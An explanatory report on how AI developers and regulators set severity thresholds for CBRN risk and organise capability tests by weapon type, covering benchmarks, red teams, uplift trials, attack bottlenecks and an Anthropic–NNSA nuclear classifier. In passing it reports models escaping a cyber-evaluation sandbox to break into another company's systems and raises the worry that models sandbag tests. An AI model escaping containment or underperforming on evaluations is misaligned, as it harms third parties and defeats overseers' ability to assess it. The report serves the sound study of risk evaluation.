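# Why AI safety tests are organised by weapon type when their goals are set by severity of harm

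## What AI developers want to prevent and how they test for it

Before they release a new model, the largest AI developers check whether it could help someone cause mass harm. Much of this checking concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which developers and officials usually treat as one group. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Each of the four is a weapon type, or "modality" in the technical literature, defined by the physical way it harms people.

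Developers and lawmakers want to prevent harm above a certain severity, measured in deaths, casualties or money, whatever the cause. The tests, however, measure how much a model can help in a field such as biology or chemistry. A test result does not by itself translate into a number of deaths, and this mismatch affects both which dangers developers look for and what they can claim when a model passes.

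### Goals in deaths and dollars

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company behind ChatGPT chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and what it will do when a model has them. A footnote on the first page defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high on purpose, and it deals with many smaller harms through other safety measures. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of late 2023 had the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had begun another revision in August 2026. OpenAI's test report for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, still uses the categories of the 2025 version.

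Other developers do not share OpenAI's number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, found no standard quantitative definition of severe harm across developers in its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It took the term to mean severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cited the UK's National Risk Register, where an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

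Two American states have written much lower figures into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

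The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 concerned harms to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act close to California's law, and the text on the New York State Senate website now has "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion. The law firm Davis Polk describes the two states' definitions as similar. The lower casualty figure made the act stricter, but AI Law Wiki notes that the amendment also reduced penalties and narrowed the set of developers covered. The wiki gives January 1, 2027 as the date enforcement begins.

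A severity floor, such as "more than 50 people", is the smallest harm that a rule or test covers. OpenAI now uses two, one in each of its frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. This is slightly narrower than the California and New York laws, which also count serious injuries. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The dollar figures in the two frameworks differ by a factor of more than 100.

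The number alone is not enough in either state. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, and the first item on both lists is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The remaining items concern models that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or that evade their developer's control. If someone used a model's advice to build a conventional bomb and killed 60 people, the incident would not qualify despite the death toll, because that kind of assistance is on neither list. Legislators in both states have therefore already combined the two principles by applying a minimum severity to every listed route and naming CBRN weapons as one of those routes.

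### From a harm to a threshold

Developers cannot test directly for an outcome such as a thousand deaths, so they have to test for something observable that stands in for the harm. OpenAI, for example, starts from its definition of severe harm and asks whether an area of ability, such as biology, could lead to it. It tests regularly for a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about in the same way with older tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. For each area that qualifies, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of who might do what with the model's help. From the threat model it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. It then tests for signs that a model has reached the threshold.

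A model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This definition includes no casualty figure, and it is the threat model that connects it to thousands of deaths. Anyone who doubts the threat model therefore has reason to doubt that the threshold is in the right place.

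Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. Most of the field uses that term, but OpenAI calls it "counterfactual assistance". The size of the uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. At the time of the Frontier Model Forum's survey, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, whereas Microsoft and Amazon compared a new model with whatever was already available. Against a fixed baseline, a model can show large uplift even if several rivals offer the same help. Against a moving baseline, each new model may add only a little to the last, and the Forum warns that many small increases can add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

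A risk threshold, by contrast, limits how probable a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that adds more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size but no probability, and this omission is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The case for organising safety work by severity rests largely on the need for measurable risk limits.

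### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a test report on a model for life-science research, includes benchmarks such as ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which cover laboratory procedures and what to do when they go wrong. Software can run most benchmarks, so developers can repeat them for every release, and OpenAI uses such "scalable" tests as its first screen. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but OpenAI acknowledges that a high score does not establish that the model has it. A low score is also only provisional evidence, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound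 on the model's ability.

An expert red team consists of specialists who probe a model for dangerous help and judge how useful its answers are. OpenAI turns to them, among others, to check what the benchmarks seem to show. The specialists can spot problems that scoring against a fixed answer key would not reveal, such as an answer that is correct but useless to anyone without ten years of training. Judging by one of OpenAI's descriptions of a worrying model, they look for detailed, accurate help that resembles a conversation with a subject expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet. Their findings are professional judgements and can vary with the people who make them.

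An uplift trial is a controlled study in which researchers set two groups the same task, allow one to use a model and limit the other to ordinary tools such as web search. The difference in performance is the uplift. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mentions trials of this kind with novices in Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the three methods, uplift trials come closest to measuring what capability thresholds describe, but they need recruits, supervision and time. Because researchers cannot let volunteers make a weapon, they have to measure a substitute, such as the quality of a written plan or success at a harmless laboratory task.

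The tests give a developer a score, an expert opinion or a difference between two groups, none of which measures the amount of harm.

### Tests grouped by weapon type

The grouping begins in developers' policies. In its survey, the Frontier Model Forum gave four features that justify special treatment for a risk: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen quickly or be irreversible. Severity is therefore one condition for inclusion, but the Forum sorted the qualifying risks by domain: CBRN, advanced cyber, and AI systems that act autonomously. Every member's policy covers at least two of the three.

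Most of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 also name weapon types among the threats they cover. Six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA) name CBRN as a group. OpenAI and Meta name biological and chemical threats together, and the Korean company Naver gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. Magic and G42 name biological weapons alone. Only Cohere's policy, which concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, has no CBRN category at all. METR's list shows no category such as "events that kill more than 1,000 people" for any of the twelve.

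Developers organise their tests by the same categories as their policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations of dangerous abilities under biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with separate sets of biological tests for the High threshold and the more serious Critical threshold. OpenAI also reaches a separate verdict for each category. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that the two GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

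Although tests are organised by weapon type, few policies treat the four types evenly, and severity influences which type gets the most work. OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category, but it prioritises the biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model could in principle be more capable in chemistry than in biology, and the indicator would then understate the chemical risk.

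OpenAI considers more than severity when deciding which risks to test for regularly. A nuclear explosion could kill thousands, yet OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. One of its five criteria for regular testing is that a risk can be measured, and OpenAI has since explained that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

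The table puts the stated goals next to the units of testing.

| Document | Stated goal: prevent or manage the risk of | Unit of testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident | CBRN, with biology first; cyber offence; loss of control |
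| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Developer's choice; CBRN assistance is a listed route to the harm |
| New York, RAISE Act after the 2026 amendment | Same figures as SB 53 | Developer's choice; CBRN assistance is a listed route to the harm |
| Frontier Model Forum, risk taxonomy | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | CBRN; advanced cyber threats; autonomous behaviour |

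People who accept the goals in the middle column still disagree about the tests in the right column. Some think tests should be organised by weapon type, because the obstacles an attacker meets, the experts who understand them and the secrecy rules that bind those experts all differ by type. Others think tests should be organised by severity, with a cap on the probability of a harm of a given size whatever weapon causes it. A third group thinks developers should design the tests by weapon type and set the thresholds by severity.

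## The case for testing by weapon type: the obstacles differ

People who want tests organised by weapon type argue that an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and that a model makes success more likely only if it helps with a step that might otherwise have ended the attempt. The obstacles to building a nuclear device are different from the obstacles to growing a pathogen. A test that ignores this difference can overstate or understate how much a model helps an attacker.

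### Threat chains and bottlenecks

A threat chain is the ordered list of steps between choosing a weapon and using it, and those steps vary by weapon type. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted attack planning, presents a chain for nuclear weapons that includes transport and a border crossing instead of production.

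Help from a model matters most at the bottleneck, the step at which most attempts fail. Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker completes step 1, p₂ the chance of completing step 2 after step 1, and so on. The chance of completing the whole attack is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Perfect help with step i would raise that chance by a factor of at most 1/pᵢ. This is an increase of a quarter if eight in ten attackers would have completed the step anyway, but it could be fiftyfold if only one in fifty would have. A high score on an easy step is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

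A test is worth building only if pᵢ is low and the model can raise it. Some steps are hard because people lack knowledge that a model can supply, and others because the necessary material is guarded.

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the same idea with a gate and a ladder in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. AI can add rungs to the ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be. A developer who knows that an outcome would kill thousands therefore still doesn't know how much closer a model has brought anyone to causing it.

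CSIS uses the ladder analogy to explain why dangerous abilities emerge unevenly. A cyberattack happens entirely online, and developers train models heavily on skills such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. A model can therefore climb most of the cyber ladder by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Biology still requires materials and physical experiments, and nuclear weapons face the greatest physical and institutional barriers of the three. The ladder doesn't measure anything, but evaluators can check its prediction that the same gain in general ability will increase some threats greatly and others hardly at all.

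Two years earlier, Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had proposed questions for judging what a language model contributes to making these weapons, in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024). He wanted evaluators to ask whether the model can produce relevant output, and whether that output is new or only repackages what is already online. In judging novelty, he paid particular attention to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, because lacking it often stops novices. He also asked whether blocking the output would be proportionate, whether the law already forbids it (export controls might), and whether anyone could block it in practice.

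Stewart also listed five ways in which a model might help. It could brainstorm a production process, diagnose technical problems, write code to simulate a design or process, design parts, or send designs to a manufacturer. He thought brainstorming help "likely nonconsequential" because books and websites probably contain the same information. But simulation code could matter a great deal where engineers depend on computer modelling, as in reactor design. His list was not specific to any one technology, and he said that future work should examine each weapon type separately because the production processes differ so much. His estimates of what models could do date from early 2024 and need rechecking with each new generation of models, but the questions do not depend on them.

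### Nuclear and radiological weapons: getting the material

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which only large industrial plants can make in quantity. Building and running such plants is beyond non-state groups, according to *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government. The report describes acquiring enough highly enriched uranium as the most difficult step in making a crude device, but says a determined group that already had the uranium might be able to find the necessary expertise. If so, a model that explains weapon physics to terrorists helps with a step they might have managed anyway, but not with the harder step of getting uranium.

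The record fits this account. The National Academies know of no terrorist group that acquired a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a radiological dispersal device in the fifteen years after an earlier US commission reported on weapons of mass destruction. But this is weak evidence about how close any group came, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, sees renewed interest among ideological groups. Its staff describe the threat of such groups acquiring nuclear material as "much more complicated" than before (NTI, 2025).

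States are in a different position because some already have the scientists and the industry. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that inspectors have long focused on the production of fissile material because enrichment and reprocessing need large facilities or give off detectable emissions, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. They argue that language models could supply some of the tacit knowledge that states lack, both in weapon design and in the fuel cycle, the industrial processes that yield fissile material. If that happened, fissile material would become easier to make and its production harder to detect.

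They rely mostly on argument. They built a mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection, but they chose its starting values themselves and offer it as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They also acknowledge a rival view, that states will struggle to absorb AI into nuclear programmes as they struggled with earlier technologies. Still, by their argument, the nuclear test worth building would measure whether an AI model improves the work of competent engineers on the fuel cycle, including the simulation work Stewart singled out. A quiz that checks whether a novice can learn nuclear physics from a chatbot would be much less informative.

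Radiological weapons also require a particular material, but it is far more common. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources, and the National Academies warn that thieves could take them. People can steal a source and spread contamination without any technical knowledge. In 1987 two people looking for scrap metal broke into an abandoned radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and took a treatment machine without knowing that it held a radioactive source. Four people died of radiation sickness, the source contaminated more than 249, and the authorities monitored over 112,000.

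This is why official concern centres on access. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) that those agencies have been particularly worried since 2001 about terrorists' ability to obtain radioactive materials. The harm from a dirty bomb, a device that scatters such material, would probably be more economic than lethal. Two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, cited in GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), found that radiation from one would cause no immediate deaths. But when a contractor accidentally released a small amount of radioactive material in a research building in Washington State in 2019, officials expected it to cost more than $100 million.

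A benchmark of radiation science would therefore measure knowledge that the scavengers in Goiânia did not need. Help in obtaining a radioactive source illegally would matter more, so a radiological test should concentrate on that. However, radiological weapons were the only type for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in novices' written plans. Models can evidently improve such plans, but better plans add little danger if attackers mostly fail because they cannot get a source.

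### Chemical and biological weapons: making and spreading the agent

According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), chemicals range from household products to nerve agents, which are extremely hard to obtain or make, as are many of their precursors (the starting chemicals). US agencies told the report's committee that terrorists tend to misuse whatever industrial chemicals they can get. Extremist groups have so far done more harm with chemical agents than with biological or radiological weapons.

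Someone who plans to steal an industrial chemical has to get access to it and disperse it, but doesn't need to know how to synthesise it. Someone trying to make a nerve agent can fail at getting the precursors, at synthesis, at scaling up from a small sample to a large batch, or at dispersal. A model that could diagnose a failed reaction might help that person a great deal, while one that listed toxic compounds would add almost nothing to what a reference book provides. A useful chemical test therefore measures practical problem-solving in production and dispersal, with tasks that use harmless stand-ins.

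Chemical weapons have several bottlenecks, which complicates the argument for testing by weapon type. Taken strictly, that argument calls for a separate test for each bottleneck. Sorting bottlenecks by weapon type is better than not sorting them, but coarser than the argument requires.

Among the obstacles to making biological weapons, researchers put most emphasis on hands-on laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Only 4 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 without.

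About 94% of each group failed, which suggests a bottleneck. Hong and colleagues had picked the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores did not carry over into finished laboratory work. Still, participants who had the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since surpassed several times, so its main result applies to a past generation.

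The results for written work are very different. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. A developer would therefore judge the model a large or a small step towards a weapon depending on whether it tested only the writing or only the laboratory work. By the bottleneck argument, the laboratory result matters more for novices, but the balance may differ for experts. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. These researchers already had the laboratory and the skill, so AI could help them with design.

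Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the premise that the need for tacit knowledge offers much protection. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document the steps for producing viruses. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The Norwegian case concerns chemistry, so it is limited evidence about living organisms. If they are right about viruses, a test of written protocols comes much closer to measuring real danger than the laboratory trial suggests. They and the other researchers disagree about where the biological bottleneck lies, which evaluators can settle only by studying biology.

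According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that practical barriers make AI's effect on real-world risk very uncertain.

A contagious pathogen can spread from person to person, reaching people the attacker never exposed. The attacker may therefore not need the quantities or the wide dispersal that a chemical attack requires. Because those later steps are easier, more of the difficulty lies in the laboratory work, and a model that made that work easier would remove much of what stands in the attacker's way.

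| Weapon type | Main obstacle for a non-state group | Model help that would matter | Model help that would add little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Fuel-cycle engineering and simulation, chiefly for states | Explaining weapon physics |
| Radiological | Getting a radioactive source | Help in obtaining a source illegally | Explaining radiation |
| Chemical | Precursors, scale-up and dispersal; for industrial chemicals, access and dispersal | Diagnosing failures in production and dispersal | Listing toxic chemicals |
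| Biological | Hands-on laboratory skill | Diagnosing failed laboratory work as it happens | Textbook biology |

### One model, two estimates

Suppose a new model is excellent at troubleshooting laboratory protocols and ordinary at everything else. This is realistic, since CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that leading models outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

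Suppose a group of novices has a 2% chance of getting through the laboratory stage of a biological attack and a 10% chance of completing everything else. Its overall chance is 0.2%, or 200 in 100,000. If the model triples the chance of success in the laboratory, the overall chance rises to 600 in 100,000. Now suppose the same group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting fissile material and a 10% chance of completing the other steps of a nuclear attack, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. Help with biology protocols would barely change this. Even if it raised the chance of completing the other steps from 10% to 11%, the overall chance would be 1.1 in 100,000.

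The model adds 400 in 100,000 to the biological estimate and 0.1 in 100,000 to the nuclear one. Even if the nuclear attack killed a hundred times as many people, the biological increase would add forty times as many expected deaths. The tripling is a generous assumption. In a pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of mid-2025 models on the core laboratory sequence at about 1.3 times, with no effect well within the plausible range. A smaller gain would shrink the biological figure without changing the contrast with the nuclear one.

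Suppose the developer reports one "mass casualty" score, the average of four 100-point tests. If the model gains 50 points in biology and 2 in each of the others, the average rises by 14, the same as if it had gained 14 points on every test. A reader who saw only the average would not know that the biological threat had risen sharply while the nuclear threat had barely changed, or which safeguards to add.

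Someone who prefers to organise by severity can reply that the right measure is the expected number of deaths across all weapons, not an average of test scores. That total would rise by the right amount, but calculating it requires the chance of success for each weapon type, and therefore a separate account of each chain.

### The steps that all four share

One objection is that much of the work in any attack has nothing to do with the weapon. Every group has to plan, raise money, buy things and avoid arrest, and a model that helped with these would help with all four types. The objection is partly right, because doubling the chance of completing a shared step doubles the chance of every attack that depends on it. That includes a nuclear attack, though its chance would still be very small.

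The best evidence against giving shared steps too much weight comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) investigated its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* through interviews and correspondence with former leaders. The cult pursued chemical and biological weapons under the same leadership and with the same secrecy. Its chemical attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Its biological programme failed because contamination spoiled its cultures, its spraying equipment worked badly, and the wind often made the equipment ineffective even when it did work.

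Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, explained the difference in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the Center for a New American Security's account of the study's launch. Trained chemists can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The cult's chief biologist specialised in viruses and knew less about bacteria, so a better hire might have changed the result. One cult is also a small sample. Still, the comparison is unusually close, because planning, money and secrecy were much the same for the chemical and biological work.

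Steps with the same name also differ between weapon types. Many industrial chemicals can be bought in an ordinary purchase, a strong radioactive source can be bought only under licence, and fissile material is close to impossible to buy. A test of whether a model can help with purchasing in general would mix these cases together.

Secrecy is harder to dismiss. Aum's leaders shelved their weapons programmes several times when they feared the police, even though Danzig's team judged the police pursuit remarkably lax. The National Academies' chemical report concluded that the FBI and its partners had identified and stopped most domestic terrorist attacks involving chemicals in the United States. Avoiding detection may have been the main obstacle for those plotters, and that obstacle is not specific to chemistry. Stewart's low opinion of brainstorming help does not settle the matter either, because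 he was judging models that answered questions, and current models can also carry out long tasks.

The objection therefore weakens the case for testing only by weapon type, but not the case for testing technical steps separately. A single test of whether a model helps a small group run a long project without being discovered would be useful for all four weapon types, and the argument from bottlenecks gives no reason against building one.

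## The case for testing by weapon type: the experts and the secrecy rules differ

Another argument for testing by weapon type is that different weapons require different experts. Whoever writes or grades a test must be able to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. A retired police investigator might be able to judge a model's advice on avoiding detection, but not whether the model had correctly diagnosed a failed cell culture, which would take a virologist. For weapons, the people with the necessary knowledge work in separate professions and institutions, and secrecy laws stop some of them from showing outsiders what they know.

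### Virologists and the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark that the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped to develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, gives the total as 279, of which 172 require images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which concern laboratory methods and troubleshooting. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test covers skills that both an ordinary virology laboratory and an attacker would need.

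The human comparison also depended on specialists. A researcher who has spent a career on one family of viruses may know little about handling another, so questions about the wrong family would make human experts look worse than they are. AI Frontiers reports that the models beat human virologists within the virologists' own areas of expertise, and that several advanced models outperformed most of them.

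Even so, the experts averaged only 21.1% on the questions that need no images, according to the Beam report. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on the same text-only questions. The best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. In 2026, a version of an unreleased model outscored every other model SecureBio had tested on the virology test.

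If practising virologists get most of the questions wrong, a chemist or a software engineer could hardly have written them. But the scores may also be low because some of the "correct" answers reflect one laboratory's habits, and competent virologists elsewhere do things differently. Only other virologists could check how often that happens.

The test also shows a limit of the argument, because running a benchmark takes much less expertise than writing one. Once the virologists had written the questions and the answer key, anyone with access to a model could run the test. Justen ran eight benchmarks, covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, ten times per model.

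Interpreting the scores takes some expertise, because a score can mislead in ways that a newcomer might miss. SecureBio found that two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on its tests of human pathogens and molecular biology. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate what those models know. SecureBio therefore corrects for refusals, and on the questions they answered, the two models did better than the unreleased model.

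Developers can also reduce refusals by removing the safeguards that cause some of them. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological requests. A developer will do that only for testers it trusts, which further narrows the pool of possible testers.

### Who supplied the biological tests for GPT-6.2

OpenAI consulted several kinds of biologist when it tested GPT-6.2 in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of four tests that Turner had not seen before.

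| Test | Source of the expertise | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | OpenAI, with 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics | Estimate how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis |
| EUREKA-Bench | OpenAI | Invent computational methods for predicting properties such as protein stability |
| Laboratory automation | Sequitur Research, an outside group | Carry out a simulated project lasting weeks, using three harmless stand-in organisms |
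| Novel-threat ideas | Two leading experts in pandemic science | Suggest biological threats in reply to short, open-ended prompts |

Bio-Probe needed working scientists because it relied on unpublished results. If the results had been online, they might have been in the model's training data, and OpenAI would have been testing the model's memory. EUREKA-Bench needed less outside help because software can check how accurately a new method predicts held-out data, although a person or program must still grade the method's novelty. Sequitur's simulation required the model to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. It assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a garage.

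The two pandemic scientists worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They posed as an adversary without specialist knowledge who was looking for a dangerous idea to pursue, and they judged the model's answers. Few people can tell whether a proposed threat is both new and workable. A list of the threats that are would itself be dangerous, so OpenAI held the exercise in a secure environment and kept the details within the testing group. It published only the overall conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

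That verdict rests on the judgement of two people, and no outsider can check it. It also assumes that the model was trying. The blogger thezvi worries that models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging. He notes that scores on OpenAI's tests for the High biological threshold fell slightly with GPT-6.2, but says his worry is general and these scores did not prompt it.

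For cybersecurity, OpenAI used a different outside firm, Irregular, whose evaluation required skills a pandemic scientist would not have. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the larger of the two GPT-6.2 models found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems during that evaluation.

### Nuclear answers that a company cannot grade

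SecureBio can publish its scores, and Justen could run its questions on his own. Much less of this is possible for nuclear weapons, because US law classes information about their design as Restricted Data, which the government shares only with people it has cleared. An uncleared employee who asks a model how a weapon works cannot check the answer, because the correct answer is secret. A cleared expert may see at once that the model is wrong, but cannot explain the mistake to the employee without disclosing secret information.

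Anthropic said it sought government help because nuclear information is sensitive. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would give dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no leading model had been tested in one before.

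After a year of this, the two organisations built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The NNSA drew on its testing to list signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into the classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

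The NNSA could not release classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Artificial prompts solved both problems. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons. If there were only slightly more than 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 4% on harmless nuclear questions.

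The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic recognised the mistake by reviewing several flagged conversations together, which didn't require a security clearance. The NNSA kept the work for which clearance matters, deciding whether a technical exchange would really help to build a weapon.

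The classifier is a safeguard, so its accuracy does not show how much Claude knows about weapons. The NNSA spent a year probing that knowledge, but Anthropic's announcement gives no findings from the work. OpenAI has met the same obstacle, as its explanation for leaving nuclear weapons out of regular testing shows.

Biologists work under different rules. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US AI Safety Institute that laboratory tests of a model's biological designs might fall under a White House policy on research that others could misuse. It also warned that foreign observers could mistake government testing with harmful agents for an offensive weapons programme. A virologist may therefore be free to discuss an answer but not to test it in the laboratory, whereas a weapons designer may know the answer but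 not be allowed to discuss it. A single procedure for both would have to satisfy both sets of restrictions, including rules irrelevant to the weapon in question.

### What expert testing costs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits outside specialists to test its models. The process takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. A developer also has to vet its testers, for two reasons. They may discover ways around a model's safeguards, which would help criminals if leaked. Many also have research careers, and early access to an unreleased model can give them an unfair advantage over colleagues.

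Better models make the shortage worse. Ahmad and colleagues expected that judges would need more and more knowledge to assess a model's answers. The virology results suggest this has already happened in that field, because a grader who would score 21% on the questions is poorly placed to mark a model that scores twice as high. Developers can look for narrower specialists, but that divides the pool of graders further.

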